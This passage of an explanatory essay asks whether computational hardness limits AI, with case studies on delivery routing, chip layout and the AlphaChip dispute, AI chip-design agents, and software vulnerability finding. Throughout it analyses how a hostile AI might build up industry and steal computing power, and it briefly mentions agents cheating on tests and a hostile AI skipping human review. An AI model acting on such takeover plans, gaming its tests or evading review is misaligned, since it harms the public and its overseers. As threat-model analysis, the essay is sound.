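Gwern puts most effort into refuting premise 1. NP-hardness concerns the difficulty of solving every instance exactly, and few practical tasks require that. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

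Typical instances can be easy even when enormous, which undermines premise 2. In one test, a planning program solved a satellite-planning problem encoded as a SAT formula with almost 20 million variables. The search took 14.5 seconds, and the program never had to undo a guess. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since ordinary solvers fail on the puzzle of the 51 pigeons, which needs only 2,550 variables.

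Another way around the limit is to use a method specialised to the case at hand. Sorting a million exam papers by comparing their marks two at a time takes nearly 20 million comparisons. But if every mark is a whole number from 0 to 100, one can count how many papers got each mark, which takes a single pass through the pile.

It may also be possible to replace a hard problem with an easier one, without solving the original. A robot that navigates a warehouse badly will do much better if the owner puts barcodes on the floor. Spies who can't calculate an encryption key may be able to steal it.

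Premise 3 ignores how much two agents can differ in speed on the same hard problem. Gwern argues that careful programming and specialised chips can make a calculation several orders of magnitude faster, which might let one agent handle inputs twice or ten times as large as another's. A capable agent can also acquire more hardware. These are good replies when the computing required grows as *n*² or *n*³, but they fail when it grows as 2ⁿ. Going from 100 items to 200 would then take about 10³⁰ times as much computing, which is more than anyone could get by buying chips.

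### When a small edge is enough

Premise 4 fails most clearly in contests such as horse races, where a fraction of a second can decide the winner. Small improvements can also matter a lot in business. A shipping company that keeps $3 of every $100 it takes in has costs of $97. If better planning cuts those costs by 1.5%, its profit rises by about half.

Gwern disputes premise 5, arguing that small advantages accumulate. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the plan 37% of the time. Raising the accuracy per step to 99.9% raises the completion rate to 90%.

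Premise 6 fails if there are enough AIs. A champion Go player needs 15 years or more of training, but anyone with the right computer can copy a champion program. Millions of copies of an AI could transform an economy even if the AI was no better than a good engineer at any hard problem.

Gwern's largest-scale example is the brain. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and humans have gone to the moon. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, but the total effect was enormous. Elephants weaken the comparison, since they have about 267 billion neurons and have achieved nothing comparable. Gwern attributes this to the demands of an elephant's huge body. Even so, as Davis objected to Bostrom, small gains in ability don't reliably bring large gains in power.

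The examples from contests have limits too. An edge helps only against an opponent who lacks it, and people resisting a hostile AI might have other AIs on their side. Much technical work also isn't a contest. If an alloy has to survive 1,000 °C, one that melts below that temperature is useless even if it is slightly stronger than a rival's.

### What the argument needs for a particular task

These replies defeat the claim that hardness limits AI in general. A narrower version could still hold for a given task. Its supporter would have to show that:

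- the task can't succeed unless someone solves the hard problem itself;
- the instances that actually come up are hard, and not only the worst ones;
- no answer that a heuristic can find would be good enough;
- the required size is out of reach for any computing the AI could get by its deadline.

The baker's delivery round fails the third test, since any sensible route will do. Breaking well-designed encryption by calculation alone probably passes the last three tests, because code designers choose problems for those properties. Adams uses encryption to show how hardness can stop any attacker, and then expects hard problems to limit AIs elsewhere too. But nobody chose the problems of running a factory for their difficulty, so the claim needs separate evidence for each one.

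People on Gwern's side can overstate their case too. The LessWrong post *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. One commenter accepted that even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some encryption, but asked why that would matter if it could take the owner and the computer apart into atoms. Another objected that this assumes such technology is possible and can be achieved in one or a few attempts with a realistic amount of computing. The objection is right, because switching to a different task helps only if that task is easier, and nobody has shown that taking people apart into atoms is easier than breaking the encryption.

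Heuristics' record of success may also be misleading, because people don't attempt searches that look hopeless. Aaronson mentions looking for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia. A computer could check any candidate, but nobody tries to find one by brute force, so the search is never counted as a failure.

Gwern concludes that anyone who wants to put limits on AI has to work out how computation translates into performance on actual tasks, and what that performance would achieve. The analysis also has to cover limits other than computation. A machine that solved every NP-hard problem instantly could plan the baker's deliveries perfectly, but the dough would still take all night to rise.

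## Logistics planning: near-optimal answers to a hard problem

Logistics means getting goods to the right place at the right time, and its best-studied part is choosing routes. In the usual form of the travelling salesman problem, a single traveller has to visit every stop and return to the start by the shortest route. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, a fleet of vehicles with limited capacity delivers a certain quantity of goods to each customer. The planner has to divide the customers among the vehicles and order each vehicle's stops so that the total distance is as short as possible. This problem is NP-hard too, because the travelling salesman problem is the case in which one vehicle can carry everything. Heuristics find very good routes for both problems.

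### Improving a route step by step

Suppose the baker's van has to visit four cafés and come back. The table gives the driving times in minutes, which are the same in both directions.

| | Harbour | Market | Park | Station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Harbour | | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Market | | | 4 | 3 |
| Park | | | | 5 |

An obvious first approach is to drive to the nearest unvisited café each time. The van goes to Park and then to Market. Harbour and Station are both three minutes from Market. If the driver picks Harbour, the van goes on to Station and then has a long drive home, so the round takes 3 + 4 + 3 + 6 + 7 = 23 minutes.

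A local-search heuristic makes small changes to a route and keeps the ones that help. The simplest change is to delete two legs and join up the pieces the other way:

1. Delete Market–Harbour and Station–Bakery, which take 10 minutes together. Add Market–Station and Harbour–Bakery, which take 7. The van now visits Park, Market, Station and Harbour, and the round takes 20 minutes.
2. Delete Park–Market and Station–Harbour, which take 10 minutes. Add Park–Station and Market–Harbour, which take 8. The order is now Park, Station, Market, Harbour, and the round takes 18 minutes.

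A round with five stops allows only five such exchanges, and none of them shortens the new route, so the search ends.

On a large map, a search like this can get stuck at a route that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. Stronger heuristics change more legs at once, or undo part of the plan and rebuild it. For fleets, *Enhancing CVRP Solver through LLM-driven Automatic Heuristic Design* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes a batch of customers, puts them back where they add little distance, and then tries exchanges within and between routes. It repeats these steps until time runs out.

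### Measuring the gap without knowing the best route

The baker could check all 12 possible rounds to confirm that 18 minutes is the shortest. Nobody can check every round when there are thousands of stops, but a bound can still show how good a route is, as the arrows did for the seating plan. Every round uses two legs at each stop, one to arrive and one to leave. The two quickest legs together take 7 minutes at the bakery, 7 at Harbour, 6 at Market, 7 at Park and 8 at Station, for a total of 35. Adding up the legs at every stop counts each leg twice, once at each end, so no round can take less than half of that, or 17.5 minutes.

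That figure is a lower bound, so the optimality gap of the 18-minute round is at most 2.9%. Because every leg takes a whole number of minutes, no round can take exactly 17.5 minutes, and 18 must be the minimum.

Serious programs get much tighter bounds from linear programming, as University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains. The program gives every possible leg a number between 0 and 1, makes the numbers at each stop add up to two, and minimises the total length. A real route uses only ones and zeros. Because the program allows these as well as fractions, its minimum can't be longer than the best route. The program then adds rules that all real routes satisfy but the current fractional answer breaks. One rule requires at least two legs between any group of stops and the rest, which prevents separate loops. Each useful rule raises the bound. When new rules stop helping much,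 the program splits the problem into routes that use a certain leg and routes that don't, and finds a bound for each group.

### The records

A laptop can find the best route between 22 cities in seconds, using an exact method that takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Newspapers often suggest that even cases this small are hopeless, and University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes one claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years for 22 cities. That is about right for a laptop that checks every order one by one. Methods based on lower bounds can solve much larger cases. In University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*, a desktop computer finds the shortest walk to 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds. By comparison, a typical driver for the parcel company UPS makes about 100 stops a day, according to FreightWaves' *UPS’ ORION software doesn’t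 defy the law of physics*.

The largest problem listed as solved exactly in University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, last updated in August 2022, has 85,900 points and comes from chip design. Solving it took from February 2005 to April 2006 and used about 136 years of processor time, according to University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. The problem with 81,998 Korean bars is slightly smaller, but it's the largest anyone has solved using travel times from a road map. William Cook and his colleagues finished it in March 2025, after about 44 processor-years.

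In the Korean case, proving that the route was the shortest took much longer than finding it. An hour after Keld Helsgaun received the data, his heuristic program, LKH, had produced a tour that turned out to be 0.09% longer than the shortest. He had the shortest tour by the next day, but the whole project took about three months because of the proof. Anyone visiting the bars could have used the tour from the first hour.

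Nobody has solved problems with millions of stops exactly, but some tours have a very small optimality gap, which is the difference between the tour's length and a proven lower bound on the shortest possible length. For 1,904,711 cities, University of Waterloo's *World TSP* shows that the first tour with a gap of 0.0474% was found in October 2011, not in 2007 as Gwern has it. The lower bound dates from June 2007, but the best tour known that year had a gap of 0.0675%. Yuichi Nagata set the current record in October 2025 with a tour 44 metres shorter than the previous best, on a journey of 7.5 million kilometres, which reduced the gap to 0.0471%. Much of the remaining gap may be due to the lower bound, which nobody has improved since 2007. For a tour of 2,079,471 stars, where Cook and Helsgaun spent more than two years raising the bound, University of Waterloo's *gaia2079471* gives a gap of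 only 0.00074%.

Finding the best routes for a fleet is much harder. CVRPLib, an online library of test problems, has a standard set of 100 instances with 100 to 1,000 customers, and researchers have proved the best plan for only 61 of them. Exact methods cannot solve instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. Heuristics still do well, and the free program PyVRP came within 0.25% of the best known plans on average in November 2024, according to PyVRP's *Benchmarks*. With delivery time windows the gap was 0.62%, and with several depots as well it was 1.01%.

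A small gap to the best known plan is weaker evidence of a good plan than a small gap to a lower bound, because the best known plan may itself be poor. This matters most for newer problems with more constraints. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) lists records for an instance with time windows and about 1,000 customers, for which the shortest known 36-vehicle plan became 2.2% shorter between 7 and 22 November 2026.

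### Heuristics written by AI

Experts spent decades refining these heuristics, and language models now write parts of them. Typically the model proposes a rule as a short program, a computer tests it on sample problems, and the results go into the next prompt. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write rules for choosing which customers to remove from a plan before repairing it. After about 1,000 calls to the model, they had a solver whose plans for the standard set were on average 0.0672% worse than the best known, compared with 0.0702% for its predecessor. The difference was not statistically significant on 90 of the 100 instances. But on ten large instances based on Belgian cities, the solver set eight new records.

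A competition in early 2026 tested this more broadly. Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge*, published 100 new instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers, together with the best plans that existing programs could find in five processor-days each. Anyone then had 30 days to beat those plans, with no limit on computing. Teams submitted 1,932 improvements. By the end, the plans were on average less than 0.1% shorter than the starting ones, and the largest gain was 0.42%. One team held about half of the final records. Its report, OptVerse CityU (2026), describes using a language model to evolve three core parts of an existing solver, but the team also made other changes, so its results can't be attributed entirely to the language model.

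Newer models haven't changed this much. In *Revisiting Learning to Delegate*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write a rule for choosing which routes to replan together. On kinds of instance that it hadn't seen during development, the rule mostly beat neural networks trained for the job, though by less than one percentage point. But it did no better than a simple hand-written rule that groups nearby routes and prioritizes customers it has chosen less often.

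AI has more to offer when nobody has studied the problem before. In contests on the Japanese site AtCoder, entrants write heuristics for an unfamiliar problem. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI model by about 9.5% after ten hours at AtCoder's 2025 world final. That December, an agent built by Sakana AI beat 804 human entrants in a regular four-hour contest, for about $1,300. The task resembled a small industrial build-up, in which entrants had to decide when to invest in machines that make apples and when to invest in machines that make those machines. The agent found a method that the problem's author hadn't foreseen.

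OpenAI's system won the 2026 final easily. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). An AI organising an unusual supply chain could therefore have a good planning program within hours, while a company might wait weeks for one.

### Plans longer than a route

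Besides routing, running a supply chain involves general planning, the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from one situation to another when each action has conditions and effects. For example, a crane can unload a ship only if the ship is in port. In the early 1990s Tom Bylander proved that a standard version of this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. These problems include everything in NP, and most experts think some of them are harder than anything in NP.

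Unlike a proposed route, a plan can be too long to check quickly. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 64 discs, the shortest solution has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves.

A workable freight plan is usually short and easy to find, because each crate only has to be loaded, carried and unloaded, perhaps with a few transfers. Finding the cheapest plan is still NP-hard. When fuel, space or time is tight, finding any workable plan can be NP-hard too, which could matter to an AI trying to run every factory and truck at full capacity. The AI could make the problem easier by keeping some trucks and stock in reserve, but its build-up would then be slower.

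### What happened at UPS

ORION, the software UPS uses to order each driver's stops every morning, is one of the best-documented planning systems in civilian use. UPS said ORION had saved it $320 million by the end of 2015, when 35,000 drivers were using it (INFORMS, 2016). The company forecast savings of $300 million to $400 million a year once all 55,000 drivers had it, partly from driving 100 million fewer miles. That is about seven miles per driver per working day, within the six to eight miles that Dataversity gives as a typical saving.

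Jack Levis, who managed the project, recalled that it was nearly cancelled in 2007 because the software kept producing routes that UPS couldn't use. The software minimised distance and took too little account of the routines that drivers and customers valued. For example, a shop that expects its parcels every morning wouldn't want them at four in the afternoon, even if the new route were a mile shorter.

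The software also lacked information that drivers had. During the rollout, trainers asked drivers about the details of their routes and added them to ORION's maps. Training took about six days per driver, and the rollout team eventually grew to 700 people. Even then, drivers sometimes changed the computed order. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* gives the example of a driver who is running early and makes an extra stop nearby. Levis thought the software and the driver did better together than either alone.

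UPS spent about a decade developing and testing ORION before the main rollout. Today's AI could probably write the route-finding program in a day, but it would still need the drivers' knowledge. An AI with its own robot vehicles wouldn't have to persuade anyone to follow the plan, but it would need another way to gather the information drivers pick up on the road. It would also still face breakdowns, wrong stock records and orders that change after the van has left.

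### One per cent or better information

The competition's organisers at CVRPLib accept that, in practice, quickly finding a plan within 0.5% of the best is arguably much more important than slowly finding a nearly perfect one. They want nearly perfect plans mainly because the same methods can help with mathematical discovery.

The baker's round gives a rough idea of what fresh information is worth. Suppose roadworks add four minutes to the drive between Park and Station. The route we proved optimal now takes 22 minutes, but the 20-minute route that the search discarded is unaffected. A baker who hears about the roadworks before leaving saves two minutes. If this happens one day in ten, road reports save an average of 0.2 minutes a day, or about 1.1% of the normal round. That is slightly more than a 1% faster route would save, and no faster route exists for the times in the table.

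In a factory, accurate information can matter far more than shorter routes. Suppose a plant runs around the clock, makes $1 million worth of goods a day, and spends $20,000 a day on deliveries. Routes that are 1% shorter save $200 a day, which is what the plant produces in 17 seconds. If the stock records are wrong and a missing part stops production for an hour, the plant loses about $42,000 of output, more than 200 days of those savings. A delivery company with thin profits might still care about the 1%, but shorter routes would hardly affect how fast anyone could build an army of robots.

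For most logistics planning, missing data is a tighter limit than computation. Instant computation would shorten typical routes by perhaps 1% and let planners revise them the moment something changed, but the revisions would only be as good as their information about the change. Complete records would prevent many stoppages but not all, because planners still couldn't predict which truck would break down tomorrow, and weather is too chaotic to forecast far ahead. Transport time is also a limit, since even with a perfect plan a container ship takes about a month to get from Shanghai to Rotterdam.

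## Chip layout: fast software search, then months of fabrication

The largest travelling salesman problem anyone has solved exactly came from chip design, and chip layout involves many similar problems. Programs quickly find good answers to these too. But a factory needs months to turn a finished layout into chips, whereas a van can follow a new route the same morning.

### From specification to working chip

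A new processor goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Specification.** Architects decide what the chip must do, how fast it must run, and how much power and area it may use.
2. **Logic design.** Engineers describe the circuits as code in a hardware language such as Verilog. Another program then translates the code into a list of small standard circuits, called cells, and the connections between them. The list also includes larger ready-made blocks, called macros, most of which are memories.
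3. **Verification.** Engineers simulate the design and compare its behaviour with a trusted reference. They keep doing this as the design changes.
4. **Placement.** A program gives every macro and cell a position on the chip.
5. **Routing.** A program draws the wires, in several layers of metal.
6. **Final checks.** Programs check that every signal arrives in time and that the layout obeys the factory's rules, for example on the spacing between wires. The team then sends the layout to the factory, a step engineers call tape-out.
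7. **Fabrication.** The factory makes a set of masks, which are patterned plates for printing each layer of the circuit onto a silicon wafer, and then processes the wafers.
8. **Packaging and testing.** Workers and machines cut up the wafer, mount the chips and test them.

Design problems found late take a lot of work to fix. If engineers find after routing that a signal is too slow, they may have to rewrite the logic and repeat every later step.

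### Why placement is hard

Even deciding whether a set of blocks fits in a given space is NP-hard. Suppose every block is one unit high and the space is six units wide and two high. Blocks with widths 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 fill it exactly, with the 3s in one row and the 2s in the other. Three blocks of width 4 have the same total area but don't fit. For any two-row space, blocks with the same total area as the space fit only if their widths split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether a list of numbers splits this way is a well-known NP-hard problem, so a fast exact method for placement would solve it too.

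Real chips usually have spare room, so keeping the wires short is harder than fitting the blocks in. Even arranging identical blocks in a single row to minimise total wire length is NP-hard. One common version of Ariane, an open-source processor that researchers use as a test case, has 133 memory blocks of the same size. There are more than 10²²⁶ ways to assign them to 133 positions.

Routing the whole chip to judge every trial placement would take far too long, so heuristics use quick estimates. They estimate wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each set of connected points and adding its width to its height. For congestion, they compare the estimated number of wires that must cross each small region with the room available. Timing depends on the slowest path a signal must travel within one tick of the chip's clock. If the clock ticks every 1.3 nanoseconds and one signal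 needs 1.4, the chip has to run about 7% slower than planned.

### The AlphaChip dispute

In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that they had trained an AI to place macros, and that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans". The method, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. It places the macros one at a time on a grid, and a simpler program then places the cells in clusters around them. The reward rises as a "proxy cost" falls. This cost is the wire-length score plus half the congestion score and half the crowding score.

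Google released part of the code in January 2022. A study by other Google staff that year found that properly implemented simulated annealing did better. Simulated annealing is a local search that sometimes accepts a worse layout, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts of Google's code, tested it on public designs and published their first results in 2023. The best-known numbers in the dispute come from these early results. According to Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, the chip-design expert Igor Markov calculated from them that Google's method took 32.31 hours, simulated annealing 12.5 hours, and a commercial tool from Cadence 0.05 hours, or three minutes. The article doesn't name the chip, but the San Diego group's newer runs on Ariane took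 a similar 36.2, 11.5 and 0.05 hours.

In 2024, Google released a version of AlphaChip that had already trained on 20 blocks from its own AI chips, and Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean published a rebuttal to the critics. They objected that the San Diego group had skipped this pre-training, used too little computing power, and perhaps stopped some runs before the program had finished learning. They added that the tests used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, older than what Google uses for its chips, and that nobody had peer-reviewed the group's work.

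The San Diego group then repeated its tests and published the results in a peer-reviewed paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025). This time it used Google's pre-trained version, gave it up to twice the suggested training, and added 7-nanometre designs. The table shows the total wire length after routing and the time each method took on the 45-nanometre designs. The human experts took less than 12 hours per design.

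| Design | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Simulated annealing | Cadence tool | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane (133 macros) | 5.0 m, 36 hours | 4.0 m, 12 hours | 4.1 m, 3 minutes | 4.7 m |
| BlackParrot (220 macros) | 33.2 m, 64 hours | 28.9 m, 11 hours | 23.1 m, 20 minutes | 25.9 m |
| MemPool Group (324 macros) | 112.5 m, 91 hours | 115.2 m, 12 hours | 102.9 m, 2 hours | 107.6 m |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that AlphaChip would have run about 2.6 times faster on the equipment Google recommends, which would cut its time on Ariane to 14 hours. But in their tests it already used eight graphics processors and 576 processor threads, while annealing used 80 threads and the Cadence tool used eight.

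AlphaChip did better on timing. Its slowest signal on Ariane was 88 trillionths of a second late, compared with 154 for the Cadence layout, so its chip could run about 5% faster. Its layouts also had less total lateness than annealing's layouts did in six of nine comparisons across the three technologies. Pre-training also helped on a design made of four copies of Google's own version of Ariane. AlphaChip learned nothing useful when trained from scratch, but the pre-trained version found a good layout after 189 hours. Annealing found a slightly better layout in ten hours.

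On the public evidence, the critics have the stronger case. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful independent reproduction of the *Nature* results by November 2025, and *Communications of the ACM* asked Google for benchmark results but received none. Google says that hardware around the world uses AlphaChip's layouts. This could be true even if the method does worse on public designs, since it was trained on Google's own chips.

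Which side is right hardly affects the answer to what limits chip design, because both use heuristics and neither tries to prove that a layout is the best possible. Google has put layouts from its heuristic into production, and the critics recommend other heuristics that companies already use. All the layouts for Ariane at 45 nanometres, including the human one, differed in power consumption by only about 3%.

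More computing could still help, mainly by replacing the proxy cost. With unlimited computing, a program could route every candidate fully and choose by final measures such as wire length and total lateness. The proxy cost is an unreliable guide to these. Among 30 good layouts of Ariane, its rank correlation with final wire length was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement, and with total lateness it was 0.09. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, simulated annealing achieved the best proxy cost but the worst total lateness.

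### Agents that design processors

AI now does much more of chip design than placement. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an AI agent from their startup, Verkor, that turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. The processor uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The design reached a clock speed of 1.48 GHz, below the specified 1.6 GHz.

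The agent's main advantage was quick and reliable feedback. It ran test programs on its design and compared the results, step by step, with those of Spike, a trusted RISC-V simulator. In one test, the processor jumped to another part of the program but still carried out an instruction it should have skipped. The agent traced the wrong result back through the simulation record to the circuit that should have cancelled the instruction. It also made some strange mistakes, such as assuming that fewer lines of code would make the circuit faster, but it corrected them using timing reports from the layout tools.

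Nobody had manufactured this processor when Tom's Hardware published *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. Its reported speed comes from software that uses an academic model of 7-nanometre technology, not a real production process. The article is probably wrong to say that AI-designed chips in general had not been manufactured. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a processor that an AI designed in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs, and press reports say a factory made it using an old 65-nanometre process. It performed about as well as an Intel 486SX, a chip from the early 1990s.

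Agents have since taken on larger jobs. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that newer models took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running language models, starting from a mathematical paper and a short description. The agent laid it out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after buying it. In August 2026 another startup, Architect Labs, announced an AI accelerator that its system had designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. It also runs on an FPGA. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes a startup's claim that its AI-designed CPU delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor core, or 3.83 times on programs that AI hadn't tuned. Those figures come only from tests before manufacture.

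The strongest evidence comes from BOOM, an open-source processor from Berkeley that people had already improved for more than a decade. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the design. In less than a month, the agents made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs, with 85% more work per clock tick and a 27% faster clock, though it took up 33% more area. The researchers had spent many months building the system that ran the agents, partly because agents can cheat by exploiting flaws in a test.

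The agents also lacked some data. Chip manufacturers keep the details of their modern processes secret, so Cui and colleagues had to give the agents an open 130-nanometre process to design for. An AI inside a chip company could get the missing details without new experiments.

Agents are still far from reliable on the hardest chip design work. The best agent scored only 16.6% on a benchmark from Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. But commercial teams are already working faster with AI's help. OpenAI says its models helped it and the chipmaker Broadcom take Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, from design to tape-out in nine months. Krishna and colleagues put the usual time for a leading-edge chip at 18 to 36 months. Jalapeño was running in the laboratory by June 2026, but deployment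 was due to start at the end of the year, according to ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026).

### Verification and the first silicon

Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that verification often takes more than half of a project's total spending. It was one of the two largest costs for their newer agent, along with making signals arrive on time. Verification takes so much effort because a company can't repair a faulty circuit with a software update. A mistake in the division circuits of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million in the mid-1990s.

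Even a small circuit has too many possible inputs to test them all. A unit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, which would take 585 years to check at a billion pairs a second. Krishna and colleagues' agent checked one such unit with about 918,000 pairs, including cases that often cause trouble. Engineers can sometimes prove that a circuit is correct without trying every input. They translate the question of whether any input gives a wrong answer into a SAT problem and use a solver like those that can rule out map colourings. This works well for many small units, but a whole processor also stores information from earlier steps, which gives it an enormous number of possible states.

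Simulation is also slow. The programs in Cui and colleagues' final test contain more than 30 trillion instructions. A software simulator running a thousand instructions a second would take about 950 years to finish them. An FPGA running a million a second would take nearly a year, although several can share the work, and a finished chip running a billion a second would take about eight hours. Some bugs are therefore much easier to find once the chip exists.

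Most first attempts at making a chip have a problem serious enough to require a second attempt. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon, down from 24% two years earlier. Mistakes in the logic were the most common reason for another attempt. Unlimited computing could in principle catch all the logic mistakes if the specification was right, but it couldn't catch a fault that depends on an unmeasured property of the factory's process.

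Human review can also slow an agent's work. Krishna and colleagues found it to be the main bottleneck in their own projects. A hostile AI could skip it, but would then have to catch all its own mistakes before paying for the masks.

### The months in the factory

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade body, said that processing a wafer took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Packaging and testing could take another six weeks. Wafers spend some of the processing time waiting for machines, so a factory can speed up an urgent batch by letting it jump the queue. But a wafer may go through more than a thousand steps, and each layer has to be in place before the next goes on top.

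Krishna and colleagues estimate that a full set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip costs over $30 million. Small corrections may need new masks only for the wiring, which saves money and several weeks. An AI with enough money could send ten different designs to the factory together and keep the best one. That could replace several rounds of fabrication with one, but ten full sets of masks would cost more than $300 million, and a mistake shared by all ten designs would ruin every chip.

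The table covers an advanced chip's development from the start of design to the first production batch. The 78 weeks for design are at the short end of the usual range. Wafer processing takes 16 weeks, and packaging takes six. The other figures are rough guesses. In the first two columns, the first version of the chip has a bug, as most first versions do.

| Weeks | Human team | Instant design | Instant design without bugs |
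|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Making the first version | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Laboratory tests | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Correcting the design | 6 | 0 | – |
| Making the second version | 22 | 22 | – |
| Laboratory tests | 4 | 4 | – |
| First production batch | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| **Total** | **162** | **78** | **52** |

Instant design roughly halves the time, and getting the chip right the first time saves another six months. Design is the main bottleneck for the human team, which would still need 84 weeks if manufacturing and testing were instant. For an AI that designs a chip in two weeks, instant design would save little more than those two weeks, while instant manufacturing and testing would save about a year and a half. As AI improves at design, slow experiments therefore replace computation as the main bottleneck.

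The figures also assume that a suitable factory has room for the order. If none does, someone has to build one. John VerWey calculated in a 2021 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that chip plants built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, needed more than three years for its first advanced plant in Arizona, from 2021 to late 2024. Robots might put up the building faster, but a plant for the most advanced chips would still need printing machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes.

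An AI could avoid the wait for fabrication by loading its design onto existing FPGAs, which takes minutes or hours, but the design would run more slowly than on a custom chip. Krishna and colleagues' agent designed an encryption circuit for both an FPGA and a 7-nanometre chip. The FPGA version could handle just over 100 gigabits a second, compared with over 400 for the chip version, which exists only as a layout.

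## Finding flaws in software: no general method but fast feedback

Unlike chipmakers, software companies can repair a product after selling it, so they release programs that still contain flaws. Some of these flaws are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider do something the owner didn't intend, such as read private files. An AI that wanted to steal money or computing power, like the one Bostrom describes, would look for vulnerabilities that nobody had repaired yet. Finding them is even harder in theory than planning delivery routes, but in practice AI has become very good at it.

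### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it behaves that way. For example, no program can tell for every program whether it deletes the customer list. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word *delete*, which a computer can check by searching.

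The argument for the customer list goes like this:

1. Take any program and call it A. Write a second program, B, that runs A in a sealed-off area where it can't touch the list. If A ever finishes, B deletes the list.
2. B deletes the list exactly when A finishes. A perfect checker for deletions could therefore tell whether any given program finishes.
3. Alan Turing had already shown in 1936 that no program can do that. If one could, someone could write a program that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite. It would run forever if the prediction was that it would finish, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever.

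Unlike the limits on NP-hard problems, this one doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, and unlimited time wouldn't remove it. Strictly, it applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 2^64,000,000,000 possible states, so a checker could in principle follow a program until a state repeated, but this could take far too long to be practical.

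The theorem means that every checker gives a wrong answer, or no answer, for some programs. It doesn't prevent a checker from finding a real flaw in a particular program, such as the world's most popular web browser.

It is also possible, despite the theorem, to prove that a particular program is safe. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. The core of Linux has tens of millions of lines. AI can now produce long computer-checked proofs, so such projects may take much less labor, but someone still has to write a specification that covers every way of abusing the program.

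### One flaw or none

Showing that a program has a flaw is much easier than showing that it has none. An input that triggers the flaw proves the flaw exists, and anyone can check this by running the program on that input. But even a million runs without a failure don't prove that the program has no flaws.

An attacker who wants to test a common program can install a copy and see in seconds whether a suspected flaw is real. At ten seconds a test, one machine can do 8,640 tests a day, and a thousand machines can do more than eight million. An experiment that takes a day can be run only once a day on each piece of equipment. Nobody else sees the failed tests, since they happen on the attacker's own machines.

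The defender has a harder job than the attacker. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities, and an attacker's search has a 10% chance of finding each one. The attacker has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of missing them all. A defender whose search has a 99% chance of finding each vulnerability still has only a 37% chance of finding all 100.

However, the defender can make an attack much less likely without finding every flaw. The table shows what happens if the defender searches first and fixes everything it finds.

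| Defender's chance of finding each flaw | Flaws left on average | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50 | 99% |
| 90% | 10 | 63% |
| 99% | 1 | 10% |

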